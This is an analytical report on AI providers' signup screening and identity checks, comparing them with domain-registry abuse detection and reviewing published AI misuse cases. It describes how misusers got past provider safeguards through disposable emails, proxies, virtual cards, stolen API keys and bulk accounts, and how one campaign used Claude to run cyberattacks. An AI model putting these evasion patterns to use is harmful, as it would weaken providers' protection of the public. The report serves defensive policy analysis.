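The key holds a secret that a thief can't copy to another device, so it helps protect honest customers' accounts from theft, which no signup check can prevent. It may also make approved accounts harder to sell, though perhaps not by much, because members can keep other ways of signing in.

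Customers who use Daybreak through Amazon Bedrock still need OpenAI's approval. This is a much stricter check than the form for Anthropic's models on Bedrock.

The process can go wrong. OpenAI removed access from some Daybreak Blue accounts after correcting a technical fault in its verification process, and asked their owners to apply again. It didn't say how many. Its support staff can't overrule a refusal or explain the checks behind it. However, a rejected applicant can still use ChatGPT, so a mistaken refusal harms them less than one at signup would.

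Anthropic also restricts its least guarded models. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. A person who passes the ordinary phone check gets Fable, so Anthropic doesn't have to judge every new customer as if they were getting Mythos.

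### Why proving identity isn't predicting intent

A passport shows who a customer is but not what they plan to do. The other checks have similar limits, and someone determined to misuse the service has a way to pass each one.

| Check | What passing it shows | What a misuser needs to pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text message | The person can receive texts at an accepted number | Their own phone, or a rented number |
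| Photo ID and selfie | The face matches the document, which gives a name and age | Their own document, a good forgery or a willing accomplice |
| Business verification | The organisation appears to exist and a real person represents it | A genuine company or a shell company |
| Trusted access | The person or organisation has a verified identity and a plausible need | A real security job, or a convincing application |

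Trusted access comes closest to assessing intent, because the provider also considers the applicant's job. But a job is only indirect evidence of intent, since an employee of a respected security firm can still misuse a tool, and a well-meaning independent researcher may have few credentials.

An identity check can still tell a provider something about intent if misusers are less willing to take it. Suppose 1 new customer in 10,000 is a misuser and the company asks everyone for identification. All the honest customers try, and 89.5% pass, the rate for the best product in the American study described earlier. Half the misusers give up when they see the request. The rest use their own documents and pass as often as anyone else, so 44.75% of all misusers pass. The odds then change as follows:

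odds after passing = odds before × 0.4475 / 0.895 = odds before × 0.5

odds after not passing = odds before × 0.5525 / 0.105 ≈ odds before × 5.3

A customer who passes the document check has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being a misuser, compared with about 1 in 1,900 for one who doesn't. By comparison, a flag from PREDATOR multiplied the odds by 200. If a tenth of honest customers also gave up, not passing would multiply the odds by less than 3. If misusers were as willing as everyone else to show a document, the result would give no information about intent.

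In this example, the check keeps out 55% of the misusers. Among a million new customers, it would turn away about 55 misusers and 105,000 honest people. Retries would considerably reduce the number of honest people turned away, and Anthropic allows several attempts. Even so, the example suggests why a company might prefer to ask only some customers for a document.

Identity checks make bulk signups harder, and they can also help a provider recognise someone it has banned and give investigators a name after a crime. To recognise a banned customer who returns, the provider has to compare each document with those it has already seen. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI explains in its instructions to users how it does this.

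Banks treat identification as only the first step. When a customer is a company, a US rule issued in 2016 requires banks to identify its larger owners too, generally anyone with 25% or more. Banks also have to understand what the customer will use the account for, and then watch for transactions that don't fit. Most of the information about wrongdoing comes from this monitoring, which an AI company would leave out if it copied only the identity check.

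### Laws and proposals on customer identity

China has the clearest legal requirement. Under rules on AI-generated content that took effect in January 2023, providers have to verify users' real identities, for example with a mobile number or a national ID number. Chinese phone companies register numbers to named people, so a phone check identifies a customer much better there than in many other countries. The rules cover services within China, so they don't identify someone abroad who downloads a Chinese open-weight model.

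In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. The companies would have had to collect at least each customer's name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and IP addresses, and make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models with potential uses in cyberattacks.

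The proposal's identification requirement was based on an order from January 2021, and its reporting requirement on President Biden's AI order of October 2023. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule, but left the 2021 order in place. The proposal was aimed at people who rent computing power, and it wouldn't have required OpenAI to identify everyone who chats with its models. It could have affected some people who rent hardware to run open-weight models after a refusal.

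In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Egan and Heim propose a similar scheme for the most advanced AI development. Cloud companies would check customers who used more computing power than a set threshold, keep records and report high-risk cases to the government. The government would adjust the threshold over time so that it caught advanced projects without burdening ordinary developers. Egan and Heim argue that controlling access to rented computing power is more precise than controlling chip sales, partly because a provider can cut off a customer at any time.

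A threshold like this works better for detecting the training of a large model than the misuse of a finished one. Training takes a great deal of computing power, which the provider can measure, but someone asking a model for help with a crime may use no more than a student does.

Export rules now give some sellers a reason to know more about their customers. A US rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026). To know whether it needs a licence, an operator has to find out which customers are Chinese companies and how much computing power they use, but not what they intend to do with it.

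On 12 June 2026, Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers after the US government ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July. Cutting off everyone is what one would expect if Anthropic didn't know most users' nationality, which a phone number from a supported country wouldn't have shown. The law firm advises AI companies to consider whether they need ways to determine it.

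### What the companies don't publish

The version of Anthropic's privacy policy in force since July allows the company to receive personal data from service providers and business partners for several purposes, including preventing fraud and violations of its usage policy. The previous version mentioned only disclosing data to them. The current policy would allow Anthropic to buy a risk score for a new email address or device, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic does so.

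Anthropic also states in the policy that it doesn't make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects by automated means alone. This is consistent with one user's suspension notice, reported by Tech Times UK, which said that automated systems had found many signals of policy violations and that staff had reviewed them. Nobody has independently confirmed that the notice is genuine, and the quoted text doesn't show whether the signals came from signup or from later use.

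OpenAI's use of device health in trusted access is a little closer to the scoring that domain registries do. OpenAI hasn't explained how much weight it gives to device health or how often it rejects legitimate applicants.

No AI provider has published figures comparable to those from EURid or SIDN. For an identity check, a provider could usefully report how many people it asked, how many passed, how many gave up, and how many it banned after they passed. For a signup score, it would also have to report recall and precision, and explain what it counted as misuse. Even a count of accounts refused or closed before their first prompt would show whether the provider acts on signup data.

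## Would known AI misusers have stood out at signup?

Most known misusers probably wouldn't have stood out as dangerous at signup. In the eight published cases below, AI companies reported a few suspicious account details, such as disposable email addresses, but nothing from signup that revealed what the customer planned to do. Those details mostly suggested that someone was opening accounts in bulk or hiding their location.

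Some clues are visible at signup in the new account's own details. Others are visible only when the company links the account to others, for example through a shared payment card. It can sometimes do this at signup, but only if the other account already exists. The rest are visible only after the customer has sent some prompts.

### Thousands of accounts for copying a model

Attempts to copy Claude continued after Anthropic announced the 24,000 fraudulent accounts in February 2026. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic attributes the largest campaign it has measured to people affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. They made over 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July and used the answers to help train Alibaba's Qwen models. Copying does commercial harm, and Anthropic argues that copied models also lack Claude's safeguards against dangerous uses.

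Alibaba's operators used two main pools of accounts. One had nearly 5,000 accounts, which used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections routed through home internet addresses. These are the fullest signup details in any of the eight cases. Honest people use virtual cards too, but thousands of new accounts sharing all three features would be hard to explain innocently. When Anthropic banned this pool, the operators quickly moved to the other one.

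Other clues appeared only when accounts were compared. In the earlier campaigns, Anthropic found that accounts used by DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of several types, which made them harder to recognise as one campaign. Anthropic also found that fraudsters most often exploited its signup routes for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, and it has tightened verification for those routes. The route a customer uses can therefore be a weak signal at signup.

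Some of the accounts in the later campaigns were far busier than others. The last column of this table divides Anthropic's published counts evenly over the accounts and days:

| Company | Accounts | Requests counted | Period | Requests per account per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | over 3,500 | nearly 3 million | Peak day | about 850 |
| Zhipu | 273 | 770,609 | 10 days | about 280 |
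| Xiaomi | over 1,500 | over 400,000 | 20 days | about 13 |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | 10 days | about 6 |

An account that sends 850 requests a day is unusual on its own, but Moonshot's accounts averaged six, which an ordinary user might send. They would have been hard to spot by volume unless the provider linked them to each other. The traffic was probably less even than these averages, and the accounts may also have sent other requests.

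### Fraud that looked like an ordinary app

A Chinese app studio used Claude to run fake personas on more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these personas talking to at least 25,000 people. Users paid for further messages and matches. The studio also used some real people, who handled video calls.

Anthropic banned what it calls a fleet of throwaway organisations, along with accounts that the studio's employees held directly, but it doesn't give the number of accounts. Most were connected to Chinese proxy networks, which resell access to AI models. A screen that recognised those networks at signup might have stopped many of the accounts, even if nobody knew about the dating apps.

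The fraud was hard to detect even while the studio was using Claude. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and no single exchange revealed that users were paying under false pretences. The studio would probably have described its intended use just as innocently on a signup form.

OpenAI has found other fraud that resembles normal work. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes accounts the company banned over suspected schemes to get IT jobs by deception. *Scam operations* (2025) covers networks, probably in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used ChatGPT for tasks such as translation and writing scripts. Honest job seekers and sales staff ask for much the same help, so a provider often needs to know what a person does with the answers to recognize fraud.

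### A state-linked hacking campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies. The group broke into a handful of the 30. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

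Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 because the attack went on for so long. At its peak, the group's software sent several requests per second, far faster than a person could type. After detecting it, investigators spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as they identified them. This suggests they found some accounts only by linking them to others.

Anthropic hasn't published how many accounts the group had or how it registered them. A state-backed group could presumably obtain convincing identities, but nobody outside Anthropic knows whether this one did.

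### Criminals who never signed up

A signup screen can't stop someone who uses another customer's account. In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that somebody was using its customers' access keys to generate prohibited content. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), a group had stolen the keys from several companies and used them to make thousands of harmful images, including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities.

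According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), some members of the group, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139, built the tools, others supplied them to customers, often at several price levels, and the customers made the images. Microsoft sued in December 2024 and two months later named four defendants, whom it places in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. These are Microsoft's allegations rather than a court's findings.

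The stolen keys gave access to a service whose customers already had to meet Microsoft's eligibility criteria and provide accurate names, locations and contact details. The companies whose keys the group stole had presumably done so, so screening them more strictly would have made no difference. Stricter screening might even make their keys more valuable to thieves.

Anthropic found a similar case involving just one person. In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist hacker attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, using only stolen keys for a month. The hacker had a list of 42 targets and got into at least 14. The hacker's requests were mixed in with those of the keys' owners, which made the misuse harder to spot.

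### One account can be enough

One Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, built a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. Anthropic reports that the system covers roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It can produce an intelligence dossier on any phone number without requiring a court order.

Anthropic banned the subscriber, but the intelligence service runs the system on its own computers with a different AI model. The ban therefore stopped further development with Claude but did not disable the finished system.

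Anthropic reports nothing unusual about the signup. A consultant who pays for a subscription and uses it to write software resembles many of Claude's other customers. A screen that flagged consultants in Mali would mostly flag people doing ordinary work.

One AI account can also support a lot of harmful activity when the bulk registration happens on other services. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a single Claude account and a French advertising agency. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, although few real people seem to have read them. More than 250 fake accounts on X promoted the articles.

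The agency registered the sites' domain names within ten weeks, about one a day on average. A registry that matched contact details might have noticed the connection, though PREDATOR, which looks at registrations in five-minute windows, could easily have missed it. Anthropic had one signup to examine, compared with hundreds of related signups at X.

Anthropic describes nine influence operations in the same report, and in at least four of them it removed just one Claude account.

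### Harm after months of ordinary use

A small team of freelancers in Russia used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones. Anthropic reports that the team designed the drones to choose targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. The team tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic doesn't report that anyone used it in combat.

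The team opened its accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 and began the drone project in mid-May. Anthropic found nine accounts while investigating suspected weapons development. The team had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work, and Anthropic doesn't say how the team used the ninth before May. The case is the closest published example to an account going from harmless to harmful use, but it doesn't prove that this happened.

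The team hid its location by connecting through rented servers. If it did this at signup, Anthropic might have recognised that the team was in a country it doesn't serve. The drone project may not have existed when the team signed up, in which case even a truthful account of its plans wouldn't have revealed the project.

Linking accounts helped Anthropic find the rest of the team, but it also connected eight accounts to weapons work they hadn't been used for. A company that linked, say, all the accounts on an office network would sometimes ban people for what a colleague did.

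### The second Tumbler Ridge account

The attacker in Tumbler Ridge killed eight people on 10 February 2026, according to paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). O'Leary says OpenAI had banned the attacker's first known account eight months before the attack, after an automated system flagged it for breaking the company's rules and a person reviewed it. OpenAI didn't tell the police because its staff saw no credible and imminent plan, but it would tell them under its current rules.

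The account OpenAI discovered later is more relevant to screening, because the company already had a banned account to compare it with. Since OpenAI found it only after the attacker's name became public, something in the account's records probably matched that name. But a name alone would have been a weak reason to refuse someone before the attack, because many people can share the same name.

O'Leary doesn't say when the attacker opened this account. If the attacker opened it before the ban, no check at signup could have linked it to the banned account, and OpenAI would have had to search its existing accounts after banning the first. She also doesn't say what the attacker used it for, so it is unclear whether blocking it would have changed anything.

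### The cases side by side

"None reported" in this table means the company published no such clue, though it may have had one. The bird flu researcher in the last row, described below, is the best exception to the general pattern.

| Case | Visible at signup | Visible only when linked to other accounts | Visible only in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copying of Claude by Chinese laboratories | Disposable emails, virtual cards and proxies in one large pool | Shared payment methods and coordinated timing | Repetitive prompts designed to extract Claude's abilities |
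| State-linked hacking | None reported | Further accounts found during the investigation | Sustained attacks at machine speed |
| Storm-2139 | None, because the group used real customers' keys | Misuse of several customers' keys by one group | Prohibited images |
| Dating apps | None reported for individual accounts | Proxy networks and throwaway organisations | Thousands of fake personas, though single exchanges looked ordinary |
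| Malian surveillance system | None reported | None, because there was one subscriber | Surveillance software |
| Russian drone team | Possibly a concealed location | Eight accounts used for ordinary work | Weapons software, months after signup |
| Tumbler Ridge | None reported | Possible match between a second account and a banned one | Rule violation on the first account |
| Bird flu researcher | Automatically generated address from a privacy email service; possibly a rented US server | None reported | Weeks of questions about risky virus research |

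The table partly supports the idea that signup screening works against large-scale misuse but misses a single determined user. The copying campaigns and the dating apps needed many accounts, which left traces that a screen could look for. The Malian consultant needed only one account, and Anthropic has not reported any such traces from it.

But a screen that looks for bulk signups can miss misusers who do a lot of harm with few accounts. It would have missed the French agency, which published thousands of articles through one account, and Storm-2139, which made thousands of images without opening any.

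### A lone user with a suspicious account

In May 2026, Anthropic found that a researcher outside the United States was using Claude to plan and analyse experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Such work could help scientists recognise a dangerous strain early if one arose naturally, but it could also help someone create one. Anthropic doesn't claim that the researcher meant harm. It judges that Claude gave only limited help because the company's safeguards had confined the work to its weakest models.

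The researcher signed up using a privacy-focused email service and an automatically generated username. They were in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude and connected through a rented server in the United States. Anthropic would have known the email address at signup and may also have seen the server. This is the best published counterexample to the idea that signup screening misses people who act alone, because it involves one person, no reported batch of accounts and at least one detail that was unusual at signup.

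Still, these details were evidence that the researcher was hiding something, not that they were studying bird flu. To use invented figures, suppose half of the people covertly doing such research have both details, compared with 1 in 200 other customers. Having both details would then multiply the odds that a customer is one of these researchers by 100 (0.5 / 0.005). If 1 in a million new customers is covertly doing this research, about 1 in 10,000 customers flagged for both details would be. That could justify asking where a customer is located, but not treating them as a biological threat.

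A rule against customers in unsupported countries could have kept this researcher out, with no need to predict anything about their work. It could also have kept out the users of three accounts that Anthropic linked to Iranian state propaganda institutions. Those users registered with foreign phone numbers and connections that hid their location. Enforcing the rule more strictly would stop some serious misuse, but it would also burden harmless customers, as described earlier.

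An apparently lone account can also belong to a reseller. Anthropic found one such account whose owner had created a random email address shortly before using it and logged in through proxies shared with a banned group of accounts. More than a dozen unrelated customers were using Claude through the account. One of them drafted a complete grant application for research on poxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. A signup screen could have caught the reseller, but it would have had no signup data on that customer.

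Records from outside the company might expose some other small groups. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) reports that someone apparently used the same email address to register a ChatGPT account and to send phishing messages. A provider could catch such an account at signup by checking new addresses against lists of known phishing senders, if someone had already reported the address.

A signup screen therefore has some chance of catching a single user who hides their location, returns after a ban or reuses an address from an earlier crime. It has very little chance of catching someone like the Malian consultant, who may have had no reason to hide anything when they opened the account.

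### Which cases never get published?

Somebody detected each of these eight cases, usually by looking at how people used the model, so it is unsurprising that all eight left clues there. Anthropic has also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but it found those through automated safeguards and investigations too. Studying more detected cases doesn't remove this bias, because they still leave out the people nobody caught.

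Some misusers were easier to catch because of what they told the chatbot. The Iranian propagandists repeatedly told Claude where they worked. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes members of an influence operation who asked ChatGPT to polish work reports that revealed how they tried to avoid detection. Misusers who are careful to share less are more likely to remain unknown, and they may also look different at signup from those who were caught.

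Companies learned of others only from outsiders. Anthropic found a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from investigators who track the Wagner mercenary group, and one in Kenya after a tip from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) notes that such activity is seldom limited to one platform, so a single company often sees only part of it.

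Companies also choose which cases to publish. In its September report, Anthropic covers a few dozen operations, a tiny part of the misuse that led to the millions of bans it counts. It says that it picked the most notable and novel cases and that they aren't typical. Routine misuse might be easier to spot at signup, particularly if much of it comes from resellers opening accounts in bulk.

The lack of signup details is weak evidence too. Anthropic and OpenAI rarely mention the phone numbers, payment records and device data they hold, perhaps for the same reason that registries keep their risk factors secret. The Malian consultant's account may have had an unusual feature that Anthropic chose not to disclose.

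Published cases also leave out a signup screen's successes, much as domains blocked at registration never appear on a blocklist. If a screen turned away 75 of 100 criminal networks, staff could later catch and report only the other 25, and the screen would look useless to readers of their reports.

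## What kind of signup screen does the evidence support?

The evidence supports using a signup score to decide how closely to check a new customer, but rarely supports refusing a customer on the score alone. The DNS Abuse Institute likewise says that detecting a potentially abusive domain name doesn't commit anyone to a particular response, which could range from doing nothing to deleting the name.

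### Responses from mild to severe

An AI provider has at least seven possible responses to a flag. This table puts them roughly in order of their cost to an honest customer:

| Step | Cost to an honest customer | What it does | Registry mistake it helps avoid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower usage limit | None for light users | Slows copying and other bulk use | Cutting someone off on a weak signal |
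| Short delay | Hours of waiting | Gives the company time to check | Letting a suspicious name work before anyone checks it |
| Email or phone validation | A few minutes | Makes bulk accounts more expensive | Trusting contact details that nobody has tested |
| Traceable payment | A barrier for people without a card | Helps to link accounts | Losing track of buyers who invent new names |
| Identity document | Loss of privacy and a risk of failing | Makes bulk abusers find more identities | Accepting an invented registrant |
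| Human review | Possibly days of waiting | Catches faulty flags | Acting automatically on a score that is usually wrong |
| Refusal | Loss of the service | Closes one route to the model | Selling thousands more names to a proven abuser |

The timing of a review matters too. The DNS Abuse Institute describes a registrar that let flagged domains go live before staff reviewed them. Abusive registrations rose at 6 p.m. on Fridays, because the buyers knew they would have the weekend to use the names. Another registrar held orders until staff had reviewed them, which frustrated customers who had to wait until Monday. The institute prefers that registrars register a flagged name immediately but suspend it until staff have reviewed it.

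An AI company can be more flexible because it can give an account partial access. A flagged customer could start immediately with a low usage limit and a less capable model, then get full access after the review.

### When is a step worth taking?

Let p be the probability that a flagged customer is a misuser. Acting against a misuser brings a net benefit b, and troubling an honest customer costs c. The expected gain from acting is:

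p·b − (1 − p)·c

This is positive when:

p > c / (b + c)

Misusers who get past the step or go elsewhere reduce its benefit, b. Suppose a typical misuser would do $10,000 of harm, but 80% of those turned away do the same harm through another service. Refusing a misuser then prevents $2,000 of harm on average. If an identity check stops 40% of misusers, its benefit is $800 per misuser.

The next table uses those two figures. The other dollar amounts are also invented.

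| Step | c | b | Act if p is above | Act if p is above, with b 100 times larger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower usage limit for a week | $0.50 | $200 | 0.25% | 0.0025% |
| Identity document | $10 | $800 | 1.2% | 0.012% |
| Refusal | $200 | $2,000 | 9.1% | 0.1% |

In the earlier example of a million accounts, about 2% of flagged customers were misusers, which is enough to justify a usage limit or a document check but not refusal. If the model gained a capability that made misuse 100 times as harmful, the same 2% would justify refusal. But the people who would misuse such a capability are probably rarer. If they were 1 in a million customers, and the flag were as informative as PREDATOR's, only 0.02% of flagged customers would be misusers, which would again justify a document check but not refusal.

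The document check passes this test only if the honest people it rejects have another way to sign up. The best product in the American study rejected about one genuine person in ten. If each of them lost access worth $200, c would rise from $10 to about $31 and the threshold would rise to 3.7%, so a 2% flag would no longer meet it.

A company also has to compare each step with the next milder one. Refusing a customer instead of asking for a document costs an honest person $190 more and prevents $1,200 more harm per misuser. The threshold for refusal is therefore about 14%, not 9%.

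Most of the harm from an AI company's screening mistakes falls on other people. Interisle argues that some domain sellers tolerate abuse because deterring it costs them more than the abuse does, while victims bear the losses. An AI company that counted only its own revenue could tolerate too much misuse for the same reason. It could also screen too strictly, because it loses only one subscription when it wrongly refuses someone, while that person may lose much more.

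### What if nobody can estimate the harm?

For a rare catastrophe, b is little more than a guess, and the answer depends almost entirely on it. Suppose again that 1 new customer in a million is planning a catastrophe and that refusal costs an honest person $200. If b is $10 million, the company should refuse anyone whose chance of being that customer is above 1 in 50,000. Only customers with a flag, whose chance is about 1 in 5,000, are above that threshold. If b is $1 billion, the threshold falls to 1 in 5 million, and the company should refuse every new customer.

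None of the published misuse cases was a catastrophe on that scale, so they do little to narrow the guess. This is a serious objection to using the formula for catastrophic misuse. It is also a good reason to limit the most dangerous capabilities to approved users, as trusted-access schemes do, because the company then doesn't have to find one dangerous customer among a million from signup details.

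### Scoring accounts again after first use

A provider can correct a poor guess at signup by scoring the account again once the customer has used it. *nDEWS* (Moura, Müller and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar system that the Dutch registry tried with domains, which judged new .nl names by the DNS lookups they received in their first 24 hours. Reported phishing names had more than 30 times as many lookups as a random sample of new names, because phishers try to reach as many people as possible before anyone takes the site down.

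The system counted each name's lookups and the internet addresses, countries and networks they came from. It then used a clustering algorithm, which needed no labelled examples, to split each day's names into normal and suspicious groups. From January to August 2015, it marked 2,956 names as suspicious, which was about 12 a day, or 0.6% of names that nobody had registered before.

Netcraft reported 47 first-time names for phishing within a day of their registration, and the system had marked 19 of them (40%). But Netcraft reported 1,553 first-time names over the whole period, so a single check after one day may come too early for most phishing. Some of the later reports may have involved legitimate sites that criminals had hacked.

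The researchers couldn't establish precision. Months later, they looked at 2,227 of the suspicious sites that were still available and found 148 very similar shoe shops that looked fraudulent, but they couldn't tell what most of the others had been. When they checked new flags daily, most were fake shops and only one or two a day seemed to be mistakes.

Political sites that spread on social media also attracted many lookups, though usually from fewer countries. An AI provider would have a similar problem with an honest developer whose new app suddenly became popular.

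The second score can start from the odds at signup. A flagged customer in the million-account example has odds of 1:50 of being a misuser. If their first day's use fits a pattern that is 20 times as common among misusers as among honest customers, the odds rise to 20:50, a probability of about 29%. This assumes that the two clues are independent, so if a customer's proxy raised the signup score, the provider shouldn't count it again the next day.

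Ordinary use should lower the score, so the company can lift the usage limit without asking the customer for anything. The company still needs to keep rescoring accounts after the first week, because some people wait before misusing them. The Russian drone team, for example, began its weapons project months after signing up. Continued rescoring also avoids the registries' mistake of treating a domain name as benign because nobody reported it within 30 days.

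### Searching for linked accounts

Once a company has proof that one account is abusive, it can search for others under the same control. ICANN may soon require registrars to do this for domains. Registrars currently have to act only on the domain in an abuse report, so an attacker may lose one name at a time and keep using the rest. The GNSO, ICANN's policy body for generic domain endings, proposed in its *DNSAM PDP 1 Initial Report* (August 2026) that a registrar with "actionable evidence" of abuse on one domain would have to check associated ones.

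The working group decided against letting predicted abuse trigger a search, because this could place heavy demands on registrars. It also excluded hacked domains. CENTR reports that people discussing the idea had asked whether a customer who was hacked could lose every domain they owned. An AI company should make the same exception for customers whose passwords or API keys were stolen.

Under the proposal, domains can be linked by a shared account, customer details, nameservers or naming pattern, among other things. But the working group warns that resellers and privacy services can make unrelated customers look connected. CircleID's *ICANN Commenters Urge Limits on Proposed Domain Abuse Checks* quotes no agreed limit on how far a search should go, but one commenter it cites, Fatima Cambronero, draws a useful distinction. Evidence that links a second domain to an abuser should lead the registrar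 to investigate that domain, but the registrar should need separate evidence of abuse before acting against it.

The distinction matters because honest customers also leave links. OSIR's *ICANN* (2026) points out that an agency buying forty variations of a client's brand looks much like a criminal buying a batch of domains. The paper comes from a registrar that sells domains through an API and so has a stake in the debate.

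Searches for linked domains find a lot of abuse but seldom find it early. In a second study of public registration data, Cheadle and colleagues at ICANN looked for domains linked to ones that had reached blocklists in late September 2025. They found at least one linked domain for 56.4% of the blocklisted domains, but could have detected only 4.6% before the blocklists did, according to CircleID's *ICANN Study Links 56% of Malicious Domains to Related Registrations*.

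Delays in the data explain part of this. Many registries sent ICANN their registration data only once a week, and the researchers estimate that receiving it within 30 minutes would have raised the early share to 10%, according to Domain Brief's *Mehr als die Hälfte der gemeldeten Missbrauchsdomains ist mit anderen Domains verbunden*. An AI company sees its own signups immediately, so it could probably do better.

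One large campaign also inflated the results. For each domain on a free blocklist, the researchers' strictest method found an average of 4.39 associated domains that weren't yet listed, but only 0.99 when that campaign was excluded. An AI company should therefore expect linked searches to look much more productive when it faces a huge bulk operation.

The proposal can't become a rule until ICANN's board approves the final report, which an April 2026 timeline in ICANN At-Large's *At-Large Workspace on DNS Abuse Mitigation PDP 1* schedules for September 2027. An AI company can search its own accounts without waiting for a rule, both when it bans someone and when new customers sign up.

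### Sharing warning signs between companies

ICANN's proposal covers only domains at the same registrar, so an abuser could still start again at another. AI companies could make it harder for refused misusers to move between them by sharing warning signs. In the example above, 80% of refused misusers do as much harm elsewhere, so refusal prevents only 20% of the harm. If shared warnings stopped half of those who moved, refusal would prevent 60%. That would triple b and lower the threshold for refusal from 9% to about 3%. Sharing warnings wouldn't affect anyone who moved to an open-weight model on their own computer.

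Some AI companies already share information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that the forum's members have exchanged information under a voluntary agreement covering weaknesses in models, dangerous capabilities and threats, including possible attackers and technical signs of an attack. The forum plans to try sharing with non-member companies. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies also use the forum to share information for detecting attempts to copy their models.

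Competition law limits how far the companies cooperate. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* cites testimony from the forum's director, Chris Meserole, that members have been cautious even in discussing how to identify copying and haven't discussed how to counter it. This is consistent with Bloomberg's report if the companies share evidence but each decides alone how to respond. The Just Security article also lists information that a Washington think tank considers useful to share, such as account indicators, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts (prompts converted into codes).

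A bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026 would protect companies that share information about certain security risks. These include copying by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that seriously threatens national security, and help with biological or cyber weapons. A company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address those risks. The bill's six categories don't include ordinary fraud, so a shared list of romance scammers would probably get no protection. The article's authors support the bill and helped develop the proposal.

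Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The question concerned coordinated delays to new AI capabilities, which raise more serious competition concerns than a warning about a stolen card.

A shared list makes each mistake more harmful, because one wrongful ban could shut a person out of several services. Sharing also puts privacy at risk, and hashing phone numbers first gives little protection, since a computer can hash every possible number and look for matches. Companies could reduce these risks by sharing only details from proven abuse, deleting them after a fixed time and telling each other when they reverse a ban. A company that finds a match should then do its own check.

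### How to test the screen

A provider should train its screen on past accounts, fix the settings, and then test it on later accounts. Most registries did this, but Premadoma's false positive rate still rose more than ninefold in daily use, so the provider has to keep measuring after launch.

Staff can find out what the screen misses by reviewing a random sample of accounts it didn't flag. This works when misuse is common. With a 5% base rate and PREDATOR's accuracy, about 16 of every 1,000 unflagged accounts would belong to misusers. If only 1 account in 10,000 belonged to a misuser, staff would have to review about 33,000 unflagged accounts to find one. For rare misuse, they would do better to sample more heavily among accounts that scored just below the threshold and adjust the estimate for the uneven sampling.

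Unlike SIDN's analysts, reviewers shouldn't know which accounts the screen flagged, so the company should mix flagged and unflagged accounts in the same queue.

The provider should also exempt a random share of customers with low-risk flags from any extra step, while monitoring their accounts as usual. Their later behaviour would show how often the flags are right, which is the screen's precision. If the screen flags 10,000 customers, the provider exempts 500 of them, and staff later ban 40 of those 500 for misuse, precision is about 8%, with a margin of error of roughly 2 or 3 percentage points. The true precision will be higher if some misuse went undetected. The experiment should exclude flags for the most serious harms.

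The same experiment can measure displacement if other providers cooperate. An independent body could count how many customers in each group were later banned elsewhere and report only the totals. If 3% of customers who faced the extra step were banned elsewhere, compared with 1% of the others, the step probably pushed some misusers to competitors.

Finally, the provider should publish its error rates, how many people abandoned or failed each check, and how many appealed successfully, broken down by country and other relevant groups. ICANN's constituency of internet service providers has asked for similar figures on false positives and appeals under the domain proposal.

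### Would monitoring prevent more harm?

The best argument against building a signup screen is that spending the same money on monitoring use might prevent more harm. All eight published misuse cases left clues in how people used the model, but few left strong ones at signup. Monitoring can also catch stolen accounts and customers whose plans change.

No AI provider has published a comparison of screening at signup with screening after some use, and the evidence from domains is indirect. The Dutch system that used a day of lookups caught 40% of the phishing names Netcraft reported on their first day, while RegCheck, in its 2023 evaluation, caught about 9% of the names Netcraft reported. That favours waiting for some use, but the tests covered different years and different sets of names. INFERMAL's findings favour screening at signup, since faster takedowns had little effect on how much abuse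 a registrar attracted, while registration restrictions were associated with less abuse. The DNS Abuse Institute says preventing abuse costs much less than dealing with it afterwards, but gives no figures.

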